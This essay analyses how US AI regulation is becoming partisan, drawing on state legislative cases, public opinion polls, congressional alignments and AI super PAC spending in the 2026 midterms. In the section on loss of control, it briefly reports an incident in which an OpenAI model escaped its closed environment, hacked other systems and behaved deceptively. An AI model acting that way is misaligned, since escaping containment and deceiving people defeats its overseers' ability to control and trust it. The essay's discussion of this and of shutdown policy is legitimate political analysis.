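AI had no settled framing when states began to regulate it. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied what kept the early bills bipartisan and what split them. They looked for four possible triggers of partisan conflict:

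- how supporters define the problem
- the policy tool they propose, such as a notice to consumers or a binding rule
- who takes part in the debate
- which established area of policy the bill falls into, since the parties already have positions on subjects such as policing

AI touches so many policy areas that regulators can often choose which one to put a bill in. The researchers call this "subsystem shopping", where a subsystem is a policy area with its own experts, lobbyists and habits of argument.

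A survey was emailed to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states took part. Of the respondents, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties, and 96% wanted careful management of AI. The table compares the parties' answers.

| View | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76 | 70 |
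| Support data privacy legislation | 70 | 61 |
| Favor formal government regulation of AI | 67 | 38 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in personalized recommendations | 53 | 48 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28 | 31 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in police use | 51 | 18 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65 | 29 |

Most of the other Republicans wanted government to monitor AI and offer incentives without formally regulating it, and 8% preferred to let companies regulate themselves. Republicans were also about 31 points less likely to support building the government's own AI expertise, which a testing agency would need. They gave private companies' views more weight than Democrats did. Both parties were about equally willing to hear from academics on specific questions of ethics or security.

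Only about 2% of the legislators answered, and they may have been unusually interested in AI. Republicans made up 65% of the sample but 54% of all state legislators, and nobody from California or Texas took part. With roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, the 29-point gap on formal regulation has a margin of error of about 17 points, so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain. The small sample also makes the agreement on whether to start regulating now look firmer than it was, since the survey could easily have missed a 15-point difference between the parties.

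*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) similarly found, in a survey conducted in 2022 and 2023, that Democrats and Republicans were closer on AI's effects than on what to do about them. But by 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, a majority of the Republican officials supported government regulation, and the parties showed signs of moving closer together.

### Idaho, Illinois and Colorado

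The state cases show how a change of framing can alter a bill. In 2019 Idaho considered rules for pretrial risk assessment, which uses algorithms to help decide whether a defendant should stay in jail before trial. The bill's first version required proof that the tools were free of bias. One legislator denied that the bias existed, and a representative of defense lawyers said the real unfairness was the existing bail system, which keeps poor defendants in jail because they can't pay.

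After the bill barely passed its committee, its sponsor, a Republican named Chaney, dropped the requirement to prove the tools fair and argued for transparency instead, saying that "at a minimum we need to see inside the black box". The final version opened the documents behind the tools to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets, and the Republican-dominated legislature passed it unanimously.

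The bail insurance industry also wanted the bill, and its trade association helped draft it. Risk assessment threatened the industry's business by helping more defendants go free without paying bail. Legislators could agree on transparency as a reason to support the bill, but an experienced lobby had worked to bring it to them.

Illinois went from a mild rule to a more demanding one. Its 2019 law, which passed with support from both parties, required employers to tell job applicants when AI would analyze their video interviews and to get their consent. In 2021 legislators proposed a reporting requirement for employers that relied solely on AI to choose candidates for in-person interviews. These employers would have to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires to the state. A Republican supporter called this "dipping our toe in the water", but others objected to the burden on small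 businesses, and a small group of Republicans voted no.

Colorado's 2021 bill addressed discrimination by insurers that used AI and other data to set prices. It required insurers to test their systems and report the results. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce were among those who opposed the bill or sought major changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified. The bill passed on a party-line vote.

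A year later Colorado paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools and set interim rules for its use. Racial bias was one of several concerns. Six academics supported the bill, and the police chiefs' association favored a pause. The only opposing witnesses were from a security trade association and Clearview AI, a facial recognition company with little lobbying experience. Some Republicans who had spoken against the insurance bill voted for this one.

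Jacobson and colleagues conclude that a new problem, such as a system nobody can inspect, is easier to agree on than an old partisan dispute that AI makes worse. The cases fit this conclusion, but they differ in more than framing. The Idaho and Colorado laws that won Republican support covered the government's own use of AI, while the Colorado insurance law and the 2021 Illinois amendment put burdens on private businesses. Republicans may have cared more about who had to comply than about how supporters described the problem. Four cases are too few to tell which explanation is right, and the difference matters for a frontier AI law because it would mainly burden private businesses.

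The researchers also chose only bills that became law, which excluded bills that failed because of partisan conflict. All of their evidence predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Before then, AI developers lobbied much less and few legislators had heard of frontier models. The researchers think the bipartisan period is ending as lobbying becomes better organized and debates turn to stronger rules.

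### Six ways to argue for AI safety

Each of the main framings for AI safety leads most naturally to certain policies. The last column is a judgment based on the evidence below and on the fights over AI bills since 2025.

| Framing | Policies it supports best | Who is likely to resist |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Published safety plans, training-data disclosure, incident reports | Companies protecting trade secrets; advocates who want stronger duties |
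| Child protection | Liability for harm to children, limits on companion chatbots | Chatbot companies, but few voters in either party |
| Work and human dignity | Reports of AI layoffs, retraining | Employers; Republicans who dislike new rules for business |
| National security | Chip export controls, tests for weapons and hacking risks | Chipmakers; Democrats wary of the security agencies |
| Corporate power | Lawsuits, independent audits, state authority | Republicans allied with the industry or with Trump |
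| Loss of control | Testing before release, a way to shut systems down | People who find the danger far-fetched |

Transparency has some of the best evidence of support from both parties, though the evidence is more about AI that makes decisions about people than about frontier models. In a University of Maryland survey, 77% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats favored making companies disclose to the government, on request, how such systems were trained. Respondents considered arguments on both sides before answering, and most supported disclosure although a majority found the argument about government overreach convincing.

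The public is less divided on bias than the state cases suggest. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a March 2024 survey that asked 1,756 Americans how important certain features were when they chose an AI service. On a seven-point scale, accuracy averaged 6.0, safety 5.7 and reducing bias 5.5, but encouraging positive social values averaged 4.6. Democrats tended to rate all four more highly. The question was about consumer choice, so someone who wants an unbiased chatbot might still oppose a law requiring one.

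### The pope, the senator and the investors

*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), a study for the Institute for Family Studies, tested moral and populist messages about AI against the industry's own. It surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, in a national sample and in six states, five of them Republican. It presented statements by five public figures in random order, without the speakers' names.

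The most popular statement came from Pope Leo XIV, who wrote that people building AI must "cultivate moral discernment as a fundamental part of their work". Of the voters surveyed, 60% agreed. Josh Hawley's claim that AI is "against the working man, his liberty and his worth" got 44% agreement. A passage on scientific progress by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, got 38%, and David Sacks's call to remove red tape so that American companies could win got 35%. Voters were almost evenly split on the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation, with 32% agreeing and 31% disagreeing.

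The institute had a stake in the results, since it campaigns against preemption and wants companies to be liable for harm. Toscano and Stone say they tried to word the questions neutrally, and some respondents complained that the survey favored the industry. The bigger problem is that the five statements differed in subject and tone as well as moral outlook. Leo asked developers to be conscientious and did not mention laws, so even someone opposed to all regulation could agree with his statement. He also wrote of justice, solidarity and "a genuine reverence for life", which could appeal to different people for different reasons. Because the statements were anonymous, the test can't show whether voters would listen to a religious leader.

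Child protection did better when the institute asked about policy. About 80% wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children, with strong support from both Trump and Harris voters. In an experiment, Toscano and Stone randomly varied a candidate's party and position on AI. Backing this liability helped Republican candidates with Trump voters and Democratic candidates with Harris voters. Republican candidates who backed preemption lost support among Republican voters in the most pro-Trump states and gained it among those in the most Democratic states. People are poor judges of what would change their vote, but random assignment makes the comparison between positions more trustworthy.

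A coalition that starts from harm to children may also be able to write a liability rule that covers catastrophes. In the survey, 70% of respondents said a chatbot persuading a depressed teenager to commit suicide should bring major fines or penalties. The shares were similar for giving instructions to a terrorist (70%) and for an AI system going rogue and shutting down a power plant (69%). It would be harder for the coalition to move from liability to testing models for dangerous capabilities.

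Concern about work produced a more specific demand, with 76% wanting employers to report layoffs caused by AI. But 47% of voters were not at all worried about losing their own job to AI within two years, and college graduates were less worried than other voters. A broader argument about dignity may reach people who feel their jobs are safe. When the research firm Engagious tested messages on focus groups, "AI is dehumanizing" did much better than "AI is making people dumber" (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). The dehumanization argument appealed slightly more to liberals than to conservatives, even though populist conservatives are among those who make it most.

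### Security, corporate power and loss of control

The table shows support by party for other framings in a June 2026 national poll of 1,007 likely voters, from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

| Measure | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems | 88 | 83 |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can control it | 84 | 83 |
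| Mandatory safety testing before release | 72 | 72 |
| Government-led rather than company-led standards | 67 | 61 |
| Export controls on AI to adversaries | 61 | 72 |
| National-security testing of the most capable models | 56 | 65 |
| Coordination with allies on standards | 55 | 49 |

The institute favors regulation, and the first two items asked people to agree or disagree, a format that tends to increase agreement. The margin of error for a gap between the parties is about 10 points, so only the gap on export controls is clearly larger than chance alone would produce.

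Support for testing was 16 points lower among Democrats and 7 points lower among Republicans when the question emphasized national security than when it asked about mandatory safety testing. The wording of the two questions also differed in other ways, but campaigners should hesitate to assume that security language will win over Republicans without losing support elsewhere. Security language has a clearer advantage for export controls, where it gives Republicans a strong reason of their own to support the policy.

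Competition with China can also become an argument against safety rules. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Change Research, 2026) found in an April 2026 survey that most voters preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead, though Republicans were more opposed to regulation. The parties divide more sharply over whether to coordinate with other countries. Fox News (2026) found that six in ten Democrats favored coordinating AI regulation with them, while six in ten Republicans favored acting alone. Some conservative men in the Engagious groups worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself. Yet most of them supported a binding international agreement, perhaps because it would restrain China too.

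Corporate power is the framing populists on both sides use most, but it is becoming more partisan. Democrats and Republicans had similar views of AI companies in 2024, but by May 2026 Democrats' views were far more negative and Republicans' had improved, according to an Axios Harris poll of corporate reputations (The Washington Times, 2026). Hawley can still attack the companies from the right, but fewer Republican voters may now start out agreeing with him.

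Loss of control won the most support in the AI Policy Institute's poll, and the Engagious tests give some idea of how to make it believable. The firm held two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants used a dial to record their reactions to a script. In the first round, the script quoted warnings from Elon Musk, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

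For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a real event, the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks now seemed plausible to people who had earlier considered such warnings guesswork. The firm was looking for a persuasive case for regulation and changed other parts of the script between rounds, so it could not isolate the story's effect. The result still makes sense, because a conservative who distrusts AI executives has little reason to believe their warnings but can judge an event without trusting them.

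### Agreement that hides a disagreement

Jacobson and colleagues warn that early bipartisan votes may reflect a "pseudo-consensus". A Republican may vote for a weak rule because it gives a new use of AI the state's approval and makes stronger rules seem unnecessary, while a Democrat may vote for it as a first step toward stronger rules. In Illinois, a Democratic legislator argued that notifying applicants might do little about discrimination while giving employers cover to use AI. If legislators support weak rules for such different reasons, a vague framing wins votes by postponing a fight over stronger rules.

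In the debate over surveillance, distrust of Trump's appointee Bill Pulte allowed Senate Democrats to vote together against renewing Section 702 under him without agreeing on what they wanted from the law. At a joint press conference on June 17, 2026, Ron Wyden still hoped to add a warrant requirement, while Mark Warner regretted losing the easiest route to renewal without major changes, according to The Intercept (2026).

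The off switch could turn out the same way. The AI Policy Institute did not tell voters what the switch would be, and it acknowledges that researchers use the idea for several things, including controlling computer chips, withdrawing access to a model, and cutting power to a data center. It also did not ask voters whether a company or a federal official should control the switch. Legislators who write a shutdown requirement, as California's did in S.B. 1047, have to make such choices.

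Other evidence suggests that some of the agreement is real. When Illinois legislators moved from requiring notice to requiring reporting, only a small group of Republicans voted no. Republicans split over Colorado's facial recognition law even though it was demanding. In most of the AI Policy Institute's policy questions, voters chose between two approaches after reading the strongest objection to each. Among all voters, 65% preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models and 22% preferred voluntary review.

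Conservatives in the Engagious focus groups distrusted "more regulation" in general but were more open to specific duties, such as reporting incidents or letting the Department of Energy test models. Participants in the first round supported the proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These findings seem to contradict the survey of state legislators, where disagreement grew as the questions moved from problems to policy tools. But that survey asked about formal regulation as a broad category, which conservatives in the focus groups also disliked. Legislators, unlike focus group participants, also have to choose penalties and enforcers while lobbyists are watching.

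A coalition can leave its members' reasons vague if its demands are exact. The Patriot Act's critics named three sections of the law, and Section 702's critics have united around the warrant requirement. Weyrich could keep detesting the ACLU because each knew what the other was asking for. AI safety has more framings but no demand as simple. Mandatory testing before release comes closest, with 72% support in each party, though the survey question didn't specify who would do the testing or what would happen to a model that failed.

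## Whether voters, candidates and donors are dividing by party over AI

Pollsters ask how much people worry about AI, whether they want more regulation, whom they trust to regulate it, and what they think of the companies. The gap between the parties can be one point on one of these questions and 36 points on another, so the even support for mandatory testing in June 2026 doesn't settle whether AI is becoming a partisan issue.

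### Concern, regulation, trust and the companies

Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* shows that the parties can share a concern about AI but differ in how much they trust the United States to regulate it. In June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. In a separate survey that March, 54% of Republicans and only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. A Democrat who wanted strict rules could still doubt that the Trump administration would write good ones.

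The table adds later polls, some from groups with a point of view. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* is a university survey. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes from Navigator Research, a progressive pollster, and *National AI Toplines* comes from Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group. *Trump and AI*, an online poll of 1,007 likely voters, lists no sponsor.

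| Subject | Answer | Poll | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | More concerned than excited | Pew Research Center, June 2025 | 51 | 50 | 1 |
| Concern | More anxious than hopeful | Navigator Research, October 2026 | 46 | 34 | 12 |
| Regulation | Government has done too little | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 77 | 53 | 24 |
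| Regulation | Want more regulation | Navigator Research, October 2026 | 74 | 61 | 13 |
| Regulator | Trust the US to regulate AI effectively | Pew Research Center, March 2025 | 36 | 54 | 18 |
| Regulator | Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 4 | 40 | 36 |
| Companies | Distrust AI developers to prioritize safety | Demand Progress, November 2025 | 78 | 58 | 20 |

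Majorities of both parties want more AI regulation. The Annenberg and Navigator polls found different gaps between the parties on this, but they asked different questions, so they don't show that the parties moved closer during 2026. Annenberg asked people to judge what the government had done, and a Republican who likes Trump may be reluctant to say he has done too little. Navigator asked what people wanted next.

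The best evidence that AI had not yet become part of the usual partisan dispute over regulation comes from a Demand Progress poll. For business in general, 65% of Democrats but only 25% of Republicans worried more about too little regulation than too much. For AI, the figures were 71% and 62%. The gap was nine points for AI rather than 40 because far more Republicans worried about too little regulation of AI than of business in general.

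Trust in the regulator depends heavily on who is in charge. In Pew's March 2025 survey, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI, compared with about a third of Republicans, so Democrats were not skeptical of regulators in general. In September 2026, 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's overall performance, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI and another 42% were unsure. Those undecided Republicans could still come to support or oppose his approach.

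One possible way around this problem is to rely on outside assessors, as the FRONTIER Act would. When Navigator asked people to pick up to three institutions they would most trust to regulate AI, 48% included independent experts from outside government and the industry, while only 33% included a new federal agency. A law that used outside assessors might therefore worry fewer people than one that relied on officials alone, though somebody in government would still have to license the assessors.

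Republicans and Democrats differ more in their views of OpenAI than of Anthropic. In the Axios Harris survey of corporate reputations, OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026). Anthropic, which entered the survey in 2026, had a one-point gap. Early that year, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the military use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. His order had evidently not turned Republicans sharply against the company by May, although without earlier ratings we can't tell whether it affected their views at all.

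### Whether the gaps are growing

Pew found Republicans and Democrats about equally concerned about AI in 2025, but it is unclear whether they were settling on a shared view or passing each other in opposite directions. Republicans had been the more worried party since 2021. In 2023, 59% of them were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 46% of Democrats. By 2025, Republican concern had fallen nine points and Democratic concern had risen five.

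Polls from 2026 suggest that Democrats were overtaking Republicans in concern about AI. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* from June found that 61% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, but sampling error could produce a gap of about 9 points. Navigator found a 12-point gap in October. Neither poll used Pew's exact question, so a new Pew survey would be a better test.

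A daily survey recorded a similar crossover in support for AI development. In *Support for AI Development*, Jones (2026) used an automated system to recruit 11 American adults a day from an online panel and ask how much they agreed with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence." The survey collected 8,551 responses between April 2024 and May 2026. On a scale from −3 to +3, average support fell from 0.99 in the first 30 days to 0.46 in the last 30. The trend differed by party, and from December 2024 onward Republicans were more supportive than Democrats.

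Jones suggests that people may welcome a powerful new technology more when their own party holds power. The timing fits, since Republicans had just won the presidency and both chambers of Congress, and Pew found a similar reversal on surveillance between the Bush and Obama years. The panel is not perfectly representative, though, and 11 people a day make only about 330 a month across all parties. The data are good evidence that the parties' trends differed over the two years, but weaker evidence that they crossed in that month. The statement is also about further development, which someone can support along with mandatory testing.

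The partisan gap on AI regulation has narrowed at least once. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reports that it halved from 32 points to 16 between 2022 and 2023, as support rose from 75% to 84% among Democratic officials and from 43% to 68% among Republican officials. This suggests that Republicans can move toward regulation when the technology becomes more visible, but the survey ended before Trump returned to office and took a position on it.

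By autumn 2026, worry about AI was widespread. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, most voters wanted new federal rules and thought neither the administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough (Political Wire, *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously*, 2026).

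A Politico poll in September asked a more divisive question, which was whether the United States should slow down to reduce the risk from AI if it might fall behind. Respondents split on this, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead over China. There was less division over the danger itself. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes the poll's finding that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

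### Polls that name the parties

If party cues matter, the gap between Democrats and Republicans should widen when people learn which party supports a policy. Demand Progress's November 2025 poll of 2,257 likely voters comes closest to testing this, because it included questions about preemption both with and without party labels.

| Answer | Parties named in the question? | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap in points |
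|---|---|---|---|---|
| States should be allowed to make their own AI laws | No | 57 | 47 | 10 |
| Preemption should not be in the annual defense bill | Yes, with each party's argument | 65 | 32 | 33 |
| Democrats should refuse to support a defense bill that blocks state AI laws | Yes | 71 | 18 | 53 |
| Republicans would be more to blame if the dispute delayed the defense bill | Yes | 79 | 16 | 63 |

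The jump from 10 points to 33 looks like the effect of a party cue, but the question also brought in the defense bill. It had Republicans arguing that AI progress was essential to national security and Democrats arguing that the provision was unrelated to the bill and unpopular. A Republican could support state laws and still not want a dispute over them to delay military funding. The last two questions are mainly about the parties' conduct, so they would divide people whatever the policy was.

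Pollsters also told Democrats, but not Republicans, that Trump and some congressional Republicans were the main people proposing preemption. After hearing this, 70% of Democrats wanted their leaders to oppose the bill, and 49% said they would be more likely to support a primary challenger to a Democrat who backed it, while 30% said less likely. Every Democrat who answered had heard about Trump, so there was no comparison group to show how much his name affected the results.

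The AI Policy Institute's June poll contains a subtler cue. One question described White House officials as considering an order to create a formal safety review, and 66% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats supported such a review. Another described federal experts as already testing models with the companies' cooperation, and 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported national-security testing. But when respondents chose between light oversight and a formal review like the one for new drugs, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans chose the review.

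Republican support for review thus hardly changed, while Democratic support varied by 20 points. Democrats may have been less enthusiastic when reminded that Trump's officials would run the tests. The emphasis on national security could also explain the 56% figure, and the questions differed in format. To separate these explanations, a pollster would have to describe a testing law to everyone in the same words and tell only a random half which party or president supported it.

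People clearly divide by party when a question asks them to compare two politicians on AI. In early 2026, Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled each of eight issues better or worse than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have done better. That 65-point gap was still the smallest of the eight, and AI also had the largest share of people (24%) who expected the two to do about the same. Opinion on AI is unusually open, but only compared with opinion on other current issues, which is sharply divided.

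### How members of Congress divide

Politicians have divided by party over AI faster than voters have. In 2024 House leaders set up an AI task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, and all of them endorsed its 85 recommendations. In 2026 NOTUS tried to classify every member of Congress and found that views on AI largely followed party lines.

It could classify 256 members, slightly less than half of Congress, as critical, positive or mixed. Its reporter emailed every member to ask whether they agreed with their category. Ten gave interviews and 38 more sent statements, and she adjusted some classifications in response. Large groups of Republicans were positive and large groups of Democrats were critical, with fewer than 15% of each party in the opposite category.

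Most of the corrections came from Democrats' staff, whose objections lowered the count of critical Democrats by about a dozen and their share by some nine percentage points. Only one Republican office asked for a change, to have its boss classified as very positive instead of mixed. Republicans were apparently comfortable as the party in favor of AI, while many Democrats did not want to be the party against it. Democratic Representative Seth Magaziner thought Trump's hands-off approach had "really set things back in Congress".

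The study's categories blur some of the same distinctions as the polls. It counted Mike Lee as positive partly because he wanted faster permits for AI infrastructure, which is weak evidence of whether he would support testing frontier models. It also counted sponsoring the GUARDRAILS Act, which would repeal Trump's order against state AI laws, as evidence of a critical view, but a Democrat could sponsor the bill mainly to oppose Trump. AIP's *Guaranteeing and Upholding Americans’ Right to Decide Responsible AI Laws and Standards* lists 35 Democratic cosponsors and no Republicans. The study also left out members with little to say about AI, who may be less partisan on the subject.

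*Newsweek* rated members on a scale from one (skeptic) to five (booster) and found less division overall. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) describes the results as largely mixed across party lines, except on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Democrats also disagree among themselves about data centers. *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (Axios, 2026) reports that Mark Warner called a proposal by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to stop building AI data centers "idiocy".

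### Two networks that fund both parties

The largest AI donors disagree about regulation, and they support candidates of both parties. They give through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future, a super PAC network that started in August 2025 with around $100 million, supports light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. The network backs Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission.

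Public First began a few months later to counter it and wants stronger safeguards. It has one committee for Democrats, Jobs and Democracy, and one for Republicans, Defending Our Values. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to a related nonprofit on the condition that the money not go to elections.

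Both networks resemble Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024. Such groups raise a large fund to punish politicians who favor rules they oppose and to support friendly candidates in either party. A business that expects control of Congress to change has good reason to support both parties. This strategy also gives donors a reason to keep their issue from becoming partisan, since a party that made opposing AI companies part of its identity would be harder to win over with money.

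In practice, the spending leaned toward one party. By late October, Rouhandeh reported, groups that promote AI had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats. Groups skeptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. Their support was more balanced. The only two candidates who received more than $1 million from them were Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, and Carlos De La Cruz Jr., a Texas Republican. These totals evidently leave out the most expensive AI contest of the year.

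That contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, where Alex Bores, a sponsor of the state's AI safety law, was running for the House. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. By Sledge's slightly lower count, the race accounted for 42% of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on primaries. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The industry's money may have helped defeat Bores, but it did not elect an opponent of regulation.

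The networks became more cautious after the primary. Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

### What the midterm results show

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole campaign. The table shows the winners of eight competitive races, using figures from Sataua and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. Estimates for South Carolina range from $4.1 million to $4.8 million.

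| Race | AI groups' spending | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future's Republican committee and a data center group, up to $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Annie Andrews (D) |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Abdul El-Sayed (D) |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, about $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Pete Ricketts (R) |
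| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future, about $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D); Public First, about $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Jared Moskowitz (D) |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Shomari Figures (D) |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future, about $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Sam Forstag (D), after Flint conceded |
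| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary; Guardrails Alliance, which favors regulation, $612,000 against her | Don Davis (D) |

Democrats won seven of the eight races, regardless of which network supported them. Leading the Future backed a winning Democrat in Florida and losing Republicans elsewhere. The Republican that Public First opposed in Colorado lost, but so did the Republicans it backed in Florida and Alabama. In a strong year for Democrats, a candidate's party predicted the result much better than the source of the AI money did.

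Stan reported that Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But Public First's own largest investment, in Bores, had also failed. Overall win rates are also weak evidence because, White explains, these super PACs often give small sums to candidates who are almost certain to win. Sam Altman of OpenAI had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

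South Carolina offers the best evidence that AI itself hurt a candidate. Graham had said in a debate, "We need to build data centers," and Andrews called her "Data Center Darline" throughout the campaign. After the election, Chow (2026) concluded in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centers had helped Democrats win. But when Andrews summarized what voters wanted, she also listed lower costs, an end to the war and better health care. Her promise to "stand up to data centers and special interests" does not commit her to any position on testing frontier models.

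Voters were less divided over data centers when they could vote on them separately from party candidates. On the same day, they rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

Republicans could conclude from the campaign that moderating their position on AI would not protect them. As lieutenant governor of Ohio, Jon Husted had welcomed data centers. In the Senate he sponsored a bill to keep households and small businesses from paying for the grid upgrades that data centers need. Groups skeptical of AI still spent more on attacking him than on attacking anyone else, and he lost to the Democrat Sherrod Brown. Those groups may have opposed him because of his earlier record or because they cared about control of the Senate.

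In Kansas, an industry-friendly campaign by Alliance for a Better Future also tried to make regulation a partisan issue. Its ad promoted AI and warned that politicians such as Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit". The candidate it supported, Senator Roger Marshall, lost. The group spent only $81,000 there, so his defeat doesn't show that the message would fail in a larger campaign or in a better year for Republicans.

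### Why salience matters more than support

Salience is how much an issue affects people's votes. Suppose that in a district of 1,000 voters, 700 favor mandatory testing and 300 oppose it. If 1% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents would change their vote over the issue, a candidate who backs testing gains seven votes and loses 30. Opposing testing would then be the safer choice despite its popularity, even without any influence from donors.

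For most of AI's short history as a political issue, regulating it has had broad support, but few people have considered it a priority. Navigator asked people to choose the five issues on which the president and Congress should focus. The share choosing AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. AI was then level with crime and taxes, but far behind the cost of living (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and health care (41%).

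Over the same ten months, the number of people who considered AI a priority tripled, while demand for more regulation rose only from 60% to 66%. Politicians therefore had more reason to take a position in the autumn of 2026 than a year earlier, although most voters still wanted roughly what they had wanted before.

Pollsters often try to measure how much an issue matters to voters by asking how it would affect their vote. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails on AI. In Demand Progress's poll, 46% said they would be less likely to vote for a member of Congress who supported blocking state AI laws, and 30% said they would be more likely. Such polls exaggerate an issue's importance because respondents consider it alone. A Republican who prefers stricter guardrails may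 still vote for a Republican who opposes them if taxes or abortion matter more to that voter.

As AI becomes a more prominent issue, more people hear party leaders' positions on it, but the prominence also leads some to form their own views, especially if AI threatens their jobs. Even worry about jobs differs by party. In Annenberg's survey, 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans were worried about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI.

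Polls before the midterms disagreed about which party had the advantage on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported on September 15 that a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small lead on which party voters trusted to handle the issue. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant advantage, and on September 29 Quinnipiac put them ahead 42% to 29%. Two weeks is a short time for opinion to reverse, so differences in wording and samples probably explain much of the change. In Quinnipiac's poll, 29% saw no difference between the parties on AI or had no opinion, the largest such share among seven issues. Both parties still have voters to win, so each has a reason to take a clearer position before 2028.

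### What sorting would look like in the polls

A national average can completely hide partisan sorting. Suppose that by the end of 2028 support for mandatory testing rose from 72% to 86% among Democrats and fell from 72% to 58% among Republicans. A 28-point gap would have opened between the parties, but if they were the same size, their combined support would still be 72%, and journalists could accurately report that a large majority wanted testing.

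A growing gap between the parties would be strong evidence of sorting if it appeared in repeated polls with the same wording, especially if it was widest among people who follow politics closely, since they hear their leaders' positions first. In polls the size of the AI Policy Institute's, the gap would have to change by about 14 points before pollsters could be confident that the change wasn't chance. They could help confirm the cause by telling a random half of the sample that Democrats sponsored a testing law. If that sharply reduced Republican support, party loyalty would explain much of the gap. If the parties then traded positions under a Democratic president, the policy itself would be unlikely to be the cause.

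The evidence would count against sorting if the partisan gap on mandatory testing stayed below about 10 points through the 2028 campaign, attentive voters were no more divided than others, and party labels made little difference. These results would mean much only if AI still ranked at least as high among voters' priorities as it did in October 2026. If AI had fallen back to 7%, a small gap would be much weaker evidence, because neither party would have had much reason to fight over AI.

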